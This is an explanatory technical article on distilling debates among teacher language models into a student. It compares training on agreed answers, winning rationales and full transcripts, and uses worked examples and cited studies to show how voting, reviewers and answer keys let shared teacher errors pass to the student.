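# Distilling a debate among teacher models into a student: agreed answers, winning rationales or whole transcripts

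## What a group of teachers can pass to a student

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and costs more to run, and the student replaces it after training. In the classic method for language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the teacher writes answers to a set of questions and the student learns to reproduce them. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a paper on the statistics of distillation, points out that a student trained to match a systematically wrong teacher also learns the teacher's errors.

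Several teachers can discuss each question before the student sees anything. The discussion produces an agreed answer, the argument for it, the arguments that lost, a record of which teachers read which others' answers, and a full transcript. A developer has to choose which of these to train on. The choice affects both the student's average accuracy and how many of the teachers' errors it repeats, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

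### How a deliberation runs

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model answer a question independently. They then gave each copy the others' answers and reasoning, told it to write an updated response, and repeated this for a fixed number of rounds. Most of their experiments used three copies and two rounds. They called this debate, though no copy has to take a side. *MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes this deliberative debate from adversarial debate, in which a judge decides between the models.

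*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 instead of copies of one model. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score. In every round, each model reads all the answers, explanations and scores from the round before and revises its own. The discussion ends when all the models agree or after three rounds, and a vote weighted by confidence produces the team answer.

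Du and colleagues print an example of revision in which two copies are asked how many gems are in a chest. It holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. The other guesses its way to 225. After reading the correct solution, it changes its answer to 560, still getting the emeralds wrong, and in the last round it writes only that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees with 595. Because that final message contains no working, a copy that gave up a right answer for a wrong one could write the same thing.

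### Why anyone distils a discussion

A ReConcile discussion among three models takes three calls for the opening answers and three more for each round, so one that runs to the round limit needs twelve. In *MAGDI*, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024) trained a student with 7 billion parameters on such discussions. The student answered in one call and wrote 217 tokens on average over five benchmarks, compared with 970 for the discussion. Training raised its average accuracy on those benchmarks from 46.2% to 56.9%, still well below the discussion's 79.2%.

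Those token counts cover only what the models write. Counts that include what they read are far higher, because every round feeds the previous responses back in. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports 33,622 tokens per question for ReConcile with four models and three rounds, 27,314 of them input, while a single chain of reasoning takes roughly 600 to 2,800. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports 17,401 to 28,631 tokens per problem for debate, and 6,170 to 12,831 for models that checked their own work in isolation. A developer who distils the debate into a student uses these tokens only once, while preparing the training data.

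### Two records of one question

An invented debate among three teachers, A, B and C, illustrates the developer's choice. The teachers must answer the question "Pens cost 2 dollars for 3. What do 12 pens cost?" Twelve pens make four packs of three, so the answer is 8 dollars. It is easy to misread 2 dollars as the price of one pen and get 24.

In Record 1, A answers 8, reasoning that four packs cost 2 dollars each. C also answers 8, but calculates that one pen costs two thirds of a dollar and multiplies by 12. B multiplies 12 by 2 and answers 24. In the next round, A keeps its answer and criticises B's, since 2 dollars is the price of three pens and 24 dollars would buy 36. B, which has so far read only the opening answers, repeats 24. A round later, B reads A's criticism, redoes the calculation and answers 8. All three agree and the discussion stops.

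In Record 2, A again answers 8, but B and C both multiply 12 by 2 and answer 24. After reading their answers, A writes that it agrees with the majority and changes its answer to 24, although no teacher has offered a new argument. The discussion stops with all three teachers agreeing on the wrong answer.

Published studies report cases like Record 2. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examined 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first. By the third round, the models had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that models usually agree on an answer that most of them already supported. Some models also seem to give in without reasoning, as A did. On a sample of 100 harder questions, *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that 5.0% of the answers that joined the agreement after a standard debate contained no reasoning step that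 the software could extract.

### What each form contains

A selector decides which argument wins. It may be a vote among the teachers, an answer key (a list of known correct answers) or another model acting as reviewer. A vote and an answer key give the same result for Record 1 but opposite results for Record 2, and this difference affects almost every form the training data can take. The table assumes that the developer keeps the answers from every round.

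| Form | Record 1, by vote or answer key | Record 2, by vote | Record 2, by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus label | "8" | "24" | Nothing: the agreed answer fails the key |
| Winning rationale | A's packs or C's unit price, ending in 8 | B's or C's "12 times 2", ending in 24 | A's opening argument, ending in 8 |
| Winning rationale plus rejected argument | A's argument for 8 over B's for 24 | B's argument for 24 over A's for 8 | A's argument for 8 over B's for 24 |
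| Discussion graph | 9 answers, 7 marked right and 2 wrong, with 18 links | 6 answers, 5 marked right and 1 wrong, with 9 links | The same 6 answers and 9 links, 1 marked right and 5 wrong |
| Transcript | The full text, ending in B's correction | The full text, ending in A's surrender | Nothing, if the key must approve the final answer |

The label "24" doesn't show that A ever disagreed. The transcript of Record 2 contains A's correct argument, but it also shows A abandoning it, and a student that learns to continue such text also learns to abandon correct arguments. Picking out A's opening argument from Record 2 as the one to teach requires an answer key, which exists only where somebody already knows the answers.

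Published systems produce these forms in different ways. *AgentArk* (2026) uses an answer key and the winning rationale. A model reads the debate logs of the teachers that answered correctly and extracts one to three chains of reasoning that reach the known answer by different routes. From Record 1 it could keep both the reasoning by packs and the reasoning by unit price. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead of an answer key. It treats last-round responses in the majority as preferred and those in the minority as rejected. Neither pen record would give it any preference pairs, because all three teachers agree by the end. To use B's opening 24 as a rejected argument, the developer would have to go back to the earlier rounds.

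The graph links each answer to the answers that the teacher that wrote it had read. Chen and colleagues built their graphs from ReConcile discussions and used an answer key to mark each answer right or wrong. *Overtaught, Underlearned* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same graphs to sort correct answers by their history: initial, sustained from the round before, corrected after an error, or recovered after a lapse. B's final 8 in Record 1 would count as corrected and A's opening 8 as initial, although both are marked right.

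### Three ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest method. The student receives the question and learns to predict a target text token by token. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *y₁* to *y_T* are the tokens of the target text, *y_{<t}* stands for the tokens before position *t*, and *p_θ* is the probability that the student, with its current parameters *θ*, gives to the next token. A token to which the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. Reducing the loss therefore means raising the probability of the target text, whether or not that text is true. Training on the label from Record 2 makes the student more likely to write 24. Training on the whole of Record 1 also trains it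 to predict B's "12 times 2", unless the developer leaves those tokens out of the sum.

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how readily students pick up a teacher's mistake through this kind of training. They taught teacher models to make a formatting error in about a fifth of their outputs, either closing a list one item early or repeating an item. Before fine-tuning, the students almost never made the error. After fine-tuning on text from the teachers, their error rates rose by 18.5 to 23.2 percentage points, close to the teachers' own rates of 18.8% to 22.0%. An error planted in one teacher differs from a wrong answer that a group converges on, but these results suggest that fine-tuning alone is unlikely to filter errors out.

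Preference learning needs two texts for the same question, one preferred and one dispreferred. It trains the student to make the preferred text more probable relative to the dispreferred one, measured against a frozen copy of the student from before training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most common version in work on debate data. Preference learning uses the difference between the two texts, which includes information that fine-tuning on the winner discards. However, a bad selector also does more harm than it would in fine-tuning. When a vote supplies the pair from Record 2, training favours 24 and also pushes the student away from A's correct argument.

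In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts and a rule scores them. Samanta and colleagues used copies of the model in training as the deliberating models, not separate teachers. They gave an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the consensus and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for their question more probable, and those that score below it less probable. Suppose a student tries the pen question four times and gets the correct answer, 8, three times and 24 once. If the reward is based on the consensus in Record 2, which is 24, the average reward is 0.25. The wrong attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each correct attempt 0.25 below it, so training makes 24 more probable even though the student never reads what the teachers wrote.

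On-policy distillation is a hybrid in which the student writes and the teacher grades every token. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), two teachers deliberate for two rounds over the student's unfinished answer. The form of the update matters a great deal, and Li and colleagues compared two forms on the same planted errors. Forward KL trains the student towards the token the teacher would have chosen, and within 42 training steps it raised the rate of early-closed lists by 13 to 23 points. With reverse KL, the size of an update depends on how probable the student already finds a token, so training barely reinforces a mistake the student hardly ever makes, and the rate rose by less than 0.05 points. Reverse KL may only delay the error, since three of eight runs with one student model acquired it over 210 steps.

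### Measuring inherited errors

A student that answers 6 to the pen question is wrong, but it did not get 6 from these teachers. A student that answers 24 may have got it from them, or it may have made the mistake unaided, since the mistake is an easy one. The inheritance rate separates these cases. Take a set *W* of questions of the kind on which the teachers agreed wrongly, kept out of the training data, and write *w(q)* for the teachers' wrong answer to question *q*. Then

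$$\text{inheritance rate} = \Pr_{q \in W}[\text{trained student answers } w(q)] - \Pr_{q \in W}[\text{untrained student answers } w(q)]$$

Average accuracy cannot replace the inheritance rate, because it can rise even as the student picks up the teachers' errors. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the teachers agree on a wrong answer to 100, all about prices per pack. The student gives the teachers' wrong answer to 12 of these before training and 40 afterwards, an inheritance rate of 28 percentage points. Its correct answers fall from 60 to 40 on those 100 questions but rise from 540 to 630 on the other 900, so its average accuracy rises from 60% to 67%.

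In a case outside language, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) show in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* that distillation can make students more accurate while also making them repeat more of their teacher's mistakes. Their models sort jets, the sprays of particles recorded at the Large Hadron Collider, into those that came from a top quark and those that did not (the background). They distilled each of six teachers into each of five students. On the standard measure of overall performance, all 30 distilled students beat the same student trained without a teacher, but all 30 also repeated more of their own teacher's false alarms. Performance still improved because distillation removed many more mistakes on background jets than it added. But the strongest teacher misjudged about half of the top-quark jets on which it was least confident. On those jets, the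 students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled students towards its mistakes. Each student had only one teacher and also trained on the true labels, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about language models that deliberate.

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which high student accuracy also did not guarantee high agreement with the teacher.

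Subtracting a baseline has precedents. Li and colleagues define transmission as the rise in the student's error rate over its starting point, on prompts held out from training. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counts a memorised example as inherited only if the teacher and the student have both memorised it and a baseline model has not. Agarwal and colleagues compare against a student trained without a teacher, which is stricter than comparing against an untrained student because any training can shift a model's answers. The test also has to sample several answers per question, because Li and colleagues found that the inherited error in Qwen3 models showed up when they sampled but not when they always took the student's most probable output.

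Measures built for discussion data can also miss inheritance. Zhou and colleagues report an under-learning rate, which is the share of training questions the student still gets wrong, counting only questions with at least one correct solution somewhere in the discussion. Record 2 would count because A's opening answer was correct. A question that every teacher got wrong in every round would not count, and the rate does not distinguish a student that answers 24 from one that answers 6.

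## How teachers come to agree on a wrong answer, and what selection lets through

Teachers can make the same mistake before the discussion starts, or a teacher with the right answer can give it up during the discussion, as A did in Record 2. Shared mistakes do a lot of damage even without discussion, because a vote can't correct them.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three teachers each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has only two possible answers. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one teacher's error on a question makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when all three teachers are right or exactly two are:

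$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The vote is right on 89.6% of questions, almost ten points better than any single teacher. With five such teachers, the vote would be right on 94.2%, and with eleven, on 98.8%.

Now suppose that all three make the same mistake on one kind of question, which makes up 10% of the total. To keep an overall accuracy of 80%, each teacher must be right on 8/9 of the remaining questions. The majority's accuracy is then

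$$0.9 \times \left[\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^3 + 3\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)\right] = 0.9 \times 0.966 = 0.869$$

Extra teachers help only on the other 90% of questions. Five reach 89.0%, and no number of them can take the vote above 90%.

This drop from 89.6% to 86.9% understates the harm to training data. A cautious developer might keep only the questions on which all three teachers agree. This works well if the teachers are independent. They are unanimously right on 51.2% of questions and unanimously wrong on 0.8%, so only 1.5% of the kept labels are wrong. With the shared mistake, 13.8% of the kept labels are wrong, slightly more than the 13.1% from a plain majority vote, because requiring unanimity throws out many right answers and keeps every shared error. Those errors also follow a pattern, which probably makes them easier to learn than random errors. A student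 that sees "24" for the pen question and the same mistake on a hundred similar questions can learn the mistake as a rule.

### How often models share a mistake

The 10% is invented, but real models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

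Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A developer who picks the strongest model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, about ten points above the average model (74.6%) but below the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlated errors. These probably explain most of it, since 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy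 would reach about 98%. But two of the models scored below 60%, and counting their votes equally with the best model's also puts the vote at a disadvantage.

### What discussion adds to a vote

A debate experiment uses several models and also lets them read one another's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by taking a vote on the opening answers, before any exchange. Over seven benchmarks, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, and an opening vote among five copies averaged 76.9%. A vote after two rounds of debate averaged 73.8%, and a vote after five rounds averaged 70.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the opening vote averaged 72.4%, and the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 69.9%.

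Qwen's whole gap comes from simple arithmetic, where the opening vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote scored 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Neither result suggests that a developer should expect debate to make the labels more accurate.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of belief. Each teacher's belief is a set of counts, one per possible answer, and in each round the teacher adds one count for every answer it reads, including its own. Suppose each of three teachers starts with four counts for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and so answers correctly 80% of the time. The three answers it reads will add, on average, 2.4 counts for the right answer and 0.6 for the wrong one. Its expected belief in the right answer after the round is

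$$\frac{4 + 2.4}{5 + 3} = 0.8$$

which is where it began. If all three answers happen to be right, its belief rises to 87.5%, and if only one is right, it falls to 62.5%, but the rises and falls cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The proof requires each teacher's belief to equal the average belief of the teachers it reads.

This model's weakness is that it ignores the arguments. A's explanation that 12 pens make four packs adds one count, the same as B's "12 times 2". If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, beliefs should drift towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), who prove that debate can beat the opening vote under certain conditions, including an "initial correct seed". Which result applies in practice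 depends on how real models respond to arguments.

*Who Convinced Whom?* tested this by separating the parts of the messages that three copies of a model sent one another. Qwen3.5-9B moved more than twice as far towards another copy's answer when it read only that copy's reasoning as when it read only the answer. Arguments therefore do persuade, but their net effect on accuracy was small. Three rounds of debate raised the majority's accuracy over the opening vote by 1.2 points for two of the three models tested and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third.

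The same experiment included a control in which the copies reconsidered their answers for as many rounds without seeing one another's. Compared with this control, debate raised the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 points in the three models. The researchers express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

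where *ρ* is the correlation between the voters' correctness. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. For the invented teachers who share a mistake on 10% of questions, *ρ* is 0.44, so the three of them count for 1.6 independent voters. On questions where the real copies had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left three copies with the weight of 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that worked alone. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the others. A developer who filters for unanimity after a debate that long will filter out almost nothing.

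*The Cost of Consensus* used larger teams of ten copies of a model and ran three rounds. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In isolated self-correction, each copy received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. A third condition replaced the other copies' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems.

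On 1,017 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of school-level word problems with awkwardly large numbers, 83.5% of the Qwen2.5-7B copies agreed on the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. But the team was less accurate after debate, at 58.8% compared with 61.0%. Teams that read about unrelated problems were the most accurate, at 63.2%. On 100 hard science, logic and accounting questions, debate raised agreement from 81.7% to 90.1%, but the accuracy gap was wider, with 60.7% for debate and 66.7% for self-correction.

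Debate did correct errors in these teams. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen copies fixed 18.8% of their wrong answers after reading the others' responses and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones. But copies working alone also fixed errors, and their teams scored slightly higher.

On GSM-Hard, by contrast, debate lowered Ministral-3-8B's agreement from 55.2% to 42.3% and its accuracy from 48.3% to 20.7%. The limit of 350 tokens per turn may explain part of this decline, since in pilot runs on the other benchmark the same limit had often stopped Ministral from giving its answer in the required format.

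Requiring the models to agree makes matters worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges read the arguments and then either voted or deliberated. The researchers instructed each judge to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. The majority held the true belief in half the panels, so accuracy started close to 50%.

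When panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during deliberation, the lowest final accuracy of the four protocols. Deliberation without a required consensus ended at 50.0%, voting at 53.8% and voting weighted by confidence at 55.3%. Neither form of voting improved significantly on the judges' accuracy before they read the arguments. Much of the loss under consensus came from panels where two of the three judges held the true belief, whose accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. Under the consensus rule, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, and judges in the majority 5.1%. A judge told to hold a false belief may be more stubborn than a teacher that has misread a price, so the loss may not be the same size in distillation.

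### When discussion corrects errors

The same study gives the best evidence in favour of debate, although that evidence comes from human judges. Reading the two debaters' opposed arguments raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Discussing the question with one another afterwards did not help, and accuracy in the groups that did so went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Teachers that revise towards a common answer are doing something closer to this group discussion than to reading opposed arguments.

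Variety among the models seems to help. Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, with different personas, and left them free to disagree. Deliberation raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. In the all-Claude panels, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, minority judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time.

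Giving different personas to copies of one model is an easier way to add variety, but it worked less reliably for Choi and colleagues. With roles such as doctor and psychologist, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.2% on medical questions after debate, compared with 82.4% by a vote on their opening answers. On school maths, a team that included a mathematician and an economist scored 80.3% after debate, compared with 93.7% by vote.

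The goal given to the models also matters. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models look for errors in another model's responses. Pairs that sought consensus scored close to the average of their two members, because the stronger model gave up correct judgments to agree with the weaker one. The researchers then told the debaters to supply evidence the other had missed, support their claims with quotations that software could check, and point out possible flaws in their own case. A judge decided from the transcript, which preserved the disagreements. Across six pairs, this was the only protocol whose average score beat the stronger model's alone.

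Choi and colleagues produced the largest gains by locking a copy's answer as soon as it was right, so that discussion could correct errors but never introduce them. Five rounds of this raised accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. Because this method requires knowing the right answers in advance, they also tested a version that let a copy keep its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. Five rounds of that version averaged 75.2% over the seven benchmarks, which is better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from a majority vote on the opening answers.

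Most of these failures come from small models that change their answers readily, and newer models may do so less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 opinion questions with models that included three versions of GPT-5.6. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a model ended with the option it had chosen at the start. However, the models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when instructed to be hostile. Opinion questions have no right answer, so these results don't show whether keeping an initial answer is useful. They do suggest that a developer should determine consensus from the teachers' final answers and ignore their expressions of agreement.

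### Three selectors

Since discussion can't be relied on to remove wrong answers, a lot depends on the selector. The table gives a rough comparison of selectors, using the invented panel of three teachers, each 80% accurate and all making the same mistake on 10% of questions. The reviewer is another model with 80% accuracy. It answers each question itself and accepts the teachers' majority answer if the two match. The percentages are for answers given before any discussion, and they assume that the answer key can be used to pick out any teacher who was right.

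| Selector | Questions kept | Wrong answers among those kept | What it passes from Record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 13.1% | "24" |
| Unanimous vote | 73.3% | 13.8% | Nothing before the discussion, "24" after it |
| Reviewer that makes the teachers' shared mistake | 87.6% | 11.8% | "24" |
| Reviewer with unrelated mistakes | 72.1% | 3.6% | Nothing, unless it also happens to answer 24 |
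| Answer key | 89.9% | 0% | A's opening argument |

A vote uses only the number of teachers behind each answer, so it passes every wrong consensus. In Record 2, it selects 24 whether the developer counts the opening answers or the final ones. Under a unanimity rule, the discussion changes the result. The opening answers of 8, 24 and 24 would fail the rule and keep the question out of the training data, but the question passes once A changes its answer to 24. A developer who filters by unanimity without an answer key should therefore apply the rule to the opening answers, although it will still pass any mistake that all the teachers made from the start. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a paper on when to overturn a majority, argues that debate may expose an error or suppress a correct minority, and that existing methods can't distinguish the two.

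A model used as a reviewer accepts errors that it shares with the teachers. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

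For Record 2, the result depends on how the reviewer reads "2 dollars for 3". If it takes 2 dollars as the price of one pen, it approves B and C and rejects A. If it reads the price correctly and also sees the opening round, it could recover A's argument. A reviewer that studies the teachers' reasoning might do better than one that only compares answers, because it could notice its own misreading when it sees A's calculation by packs. But the developer can't rely on this without testing the reviewer on some questions whose answers are already known.

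An answer key checks only the final answer, so it can accept a faulty argument. Suppose a fourth teacher, D, takes "2 dollars for 3" to mean a discount of one third on pens that normally cost a dollar. D takes a third off 12 dollars and gets 8. The key accepts this argument as well as A's because both give 8. For 20 pens at 2 dollars for 5, the right answer is still 8 dollars, but D would read the offer as a discount of one fifth, take a fifth off 20 dollars and get 16. A student that learned D's method from an accepted example would get the new question wrong.

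Discussion may make such mismatches between answer and argument more common. *Who Convinced Whom?* interrupted models right after they read the others' messages and forced them to answer before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen3.5-9B copies that went on to change their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed it while working alone. When B switches to 8 in Record 1, its new working may be what changed its answer, or B may have taken the 8 from A and then written working to fit. Filtering with an answer key keeps B's text in either case.

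Models can get multiple-choice questions right by luck. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer on 98.7%. The 98.4% alone therefore doesn't show that an answer key could recover nearly everything that the vote lost. Real models don't guess at random, and they tend to fail together, so much of the 98.4% must be knowledge. On the hardest questions, though, selecting by the answer key would keep some arguments that only justify a lucky pick. The same models also supported their claims poorly. In written answers to other questions, only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct.

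### Why filtering with an answer key hides inheritance

Filtering with an answer key also limits what a distillation experiment can show. If the developer removes every wrong consensus answer before training, the student never learns from those answers, so a low inheritance rate shows only that the filter worked.

In the hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, training raised the number of answers about prices per pack that looked inherited from the teachers from 12 to 40. If the developer had first used an answer key to remove the teachers' wrong answers to such questions, the number might have stayed near 12, whether the student trained on labels, rationales or transcripts. All three forms would then look equally safe because the error had been removed from each of them. The number could also fall below 12 if the developer had used the key to recover arguments like A's and the student had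 learned from them. That benefit would be real, but it would be due to the key.

In such an experiment, the student may still inherit bad reasoning like D's, which passes the answer-key check, and give wrong answers when the numbers change. It may also inherit errors from rejected arguments if the developer keeps them as negative examples. These effects are worth measuring, but they can't show how much harm each form would do where no answer key exists, which is where a developer most needs to know.

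Published systems are also hard to compare because they use different selectors. If a student trained with *AgentArk*'s answer key repeated fewer of its teachers' errors than one trained with Samanta and colleagues' majority vote, the reason could be the form of the training data or the selector that chose it. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training two sets of students on the same discussions, with one student per form of training data in each set. One set would train on whatever a vote passes, including wrong consensus, and the other on what an answer key passes. The experimenter would then test all the students on new questions of the kind the teachers had got wrong. Finding those questions and scoring the answers would still require the key, but the experimenter would have to keep it out of the vote-selected training data.

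## Training on the agreed answer alone

A bare answer contains none of the teachers' reasoning, so the student can't learn D's discount argument or A's concession from it, but the student can still learn the wrong answer, "24". Whether it does depends on how the developer turns the answer into a training signal and on the labels of similar questions.

### Three signals from one answer

A hard label treats the agreed answer *â* as the only right one. Supervised fine-tuning on it minimises

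$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\hat a \mid q)$$

A soft label keeps the vote shares. If *v(a)* is the share of teachers that gave answer *a*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = -\sum_a v(a)\,\log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

In Record 2, one third of the opening answers are 8 and two thirds are 24, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match those shares. A developer can get the same effect by training on each teacher's answer separately, "24" twice and "8" once. After the discussion, all three teachers answer 24, so the soft label is identical to the hard one. To record A's disagreement in the label, a developer has to take the vote shares from the opening answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that reducing a set of answers to its majority can lose information about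 which answers deserve a reward but can never add any.

The agreed answer, *â*, can also serve as a reward, as it did for Samanta and colleagues. A student's response *y* scores 1 if its final answer, ans(*y*), is *â*, and 0 otherwise. Most of the evidence on this signal comes from test-time reinforcement learning, in which one model's own attempts replace the teachers. In the original version, *TTRL* (2025), the model writes 64 responses to each unlabelled question. The most common answer becomes the label, and the model trains on 32 of the responses.

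### When a student can do better than its labels

Suppose the student treats all questions of some kind alike, and write *π(a)* for the share of those questions whose label is *a*. The average loss from hard labels is then

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p_\theta(a) = H(\pi) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of the labels, doesn't depend on the student. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the label shares, and is zero only when the two are equal. A fully trained student therefore reproduces the label shares for each kind of question it can distinguish.

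A student trained only on the agreed answers can become more accurate than its labels. Suppose each question has five options and 20% of the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the four wrong options. The student learns to give the right option a probability of 80% and each wrong option 5%. If it always picks the most probable option, it is right every time. If it samples an answer in proportion to these probabilities, it is right 80% of the time, the same as its labels.

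Now suppose the wrong 20% of labels are all on questions about prices per pack, and each comes from multiplying the number of pens by the price of a pack. The labels are as accurate as before, but the student learns this mistake for pack prices and the right method elsewhere, so it scores 80% however it picks its answers. Record 2 contributes one such label, though a single "24" among many correctly labelled pack questions would probably do little damage.

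A student can do worse than its labels when only some of them contain a shared mistake. If 60% of the labels on questions about pack prices contain the mistake and 40% are right, a student that gives its most probable answer will make the mistake on every such question. A less capable student can avoid the mistake if it can't tell pack prices from other prices, because the wrong labels are then a minority of a larger group and it still learns the right method. A more capable student is more likely to notice the distinction and learn the mistake exactly.

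Experiments with classifiers support the favourable half of this argument. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) trained networks on labels with scattered errors, then skewed the errors towards particular wrong classes, including those most easily confused with the right class. The networks performed about as well with skewed errors as with scattered ones until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. But the correct label was still the most common one for each class, whereas it never appears on the invented pack questions. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a guarantee for errors that are equally likely to fall on any wrong class. It leaves to future work errors that depend on the particular question, which include a wrong consensus.

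Adding voters doesn't solve the problem either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. They consider a question with two possible answers, on which each independent attempt is right with probability *ρ*. Let *B* be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the chance that *m* sampled votes fail to pick the more probable answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

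$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

If *ρ* is 0.6, three votes give the right label 64.8% of the time, and 201 votes give it at least 98.2% of the time. If *ρ* is 0.4, three votes are right 35.2% of the time, and 201 votes are right at most 1.8% of the time. Extra votes make a wrong majority more likely when *ρ* is below 0.5. For example, two hundred more copies of B would mostly answer 24 to the question about the pens.

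Wang and colleagues argue that detecting the error *B* generally requires outside information, since a decisive wrong majority looks just like a decisive right one. Their training method therefore addresses only *V* by making smaller updates where the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest rival method in 24 of 30 tests.

### How good the labels are on hard questions

A student has most to learn from the questions it finds hard, and votes are least reliable on those questions. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Simplify, Agree, Distill* by having Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, attempt each of 29,434 maths problems eight times. They counted the model as unsure on the 9,218 problems where no more than six attempts agreed. On 28% of these, no answer came up in at least half the attempts, so there was no usable vote. On the rest, the majority was right 69%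 of the time. Over all 29,434 problems, 9% had no usable vote, and the majority was right on 87% of the rest.

These figures also imply that when seven or eight attempts agreed, the majority was still wrong about 7% of the time. That is roughly 1,400 problems, or about two fifths of all the wrong majorities in the data. A developer who keeps only the near-unanimous labels would discard almost a third of the problems, including most of the hard ones, and still train on those 1,400 errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that filtering out wrong labels can also leave a set of questions too poor to teach the student to handle hard ones.

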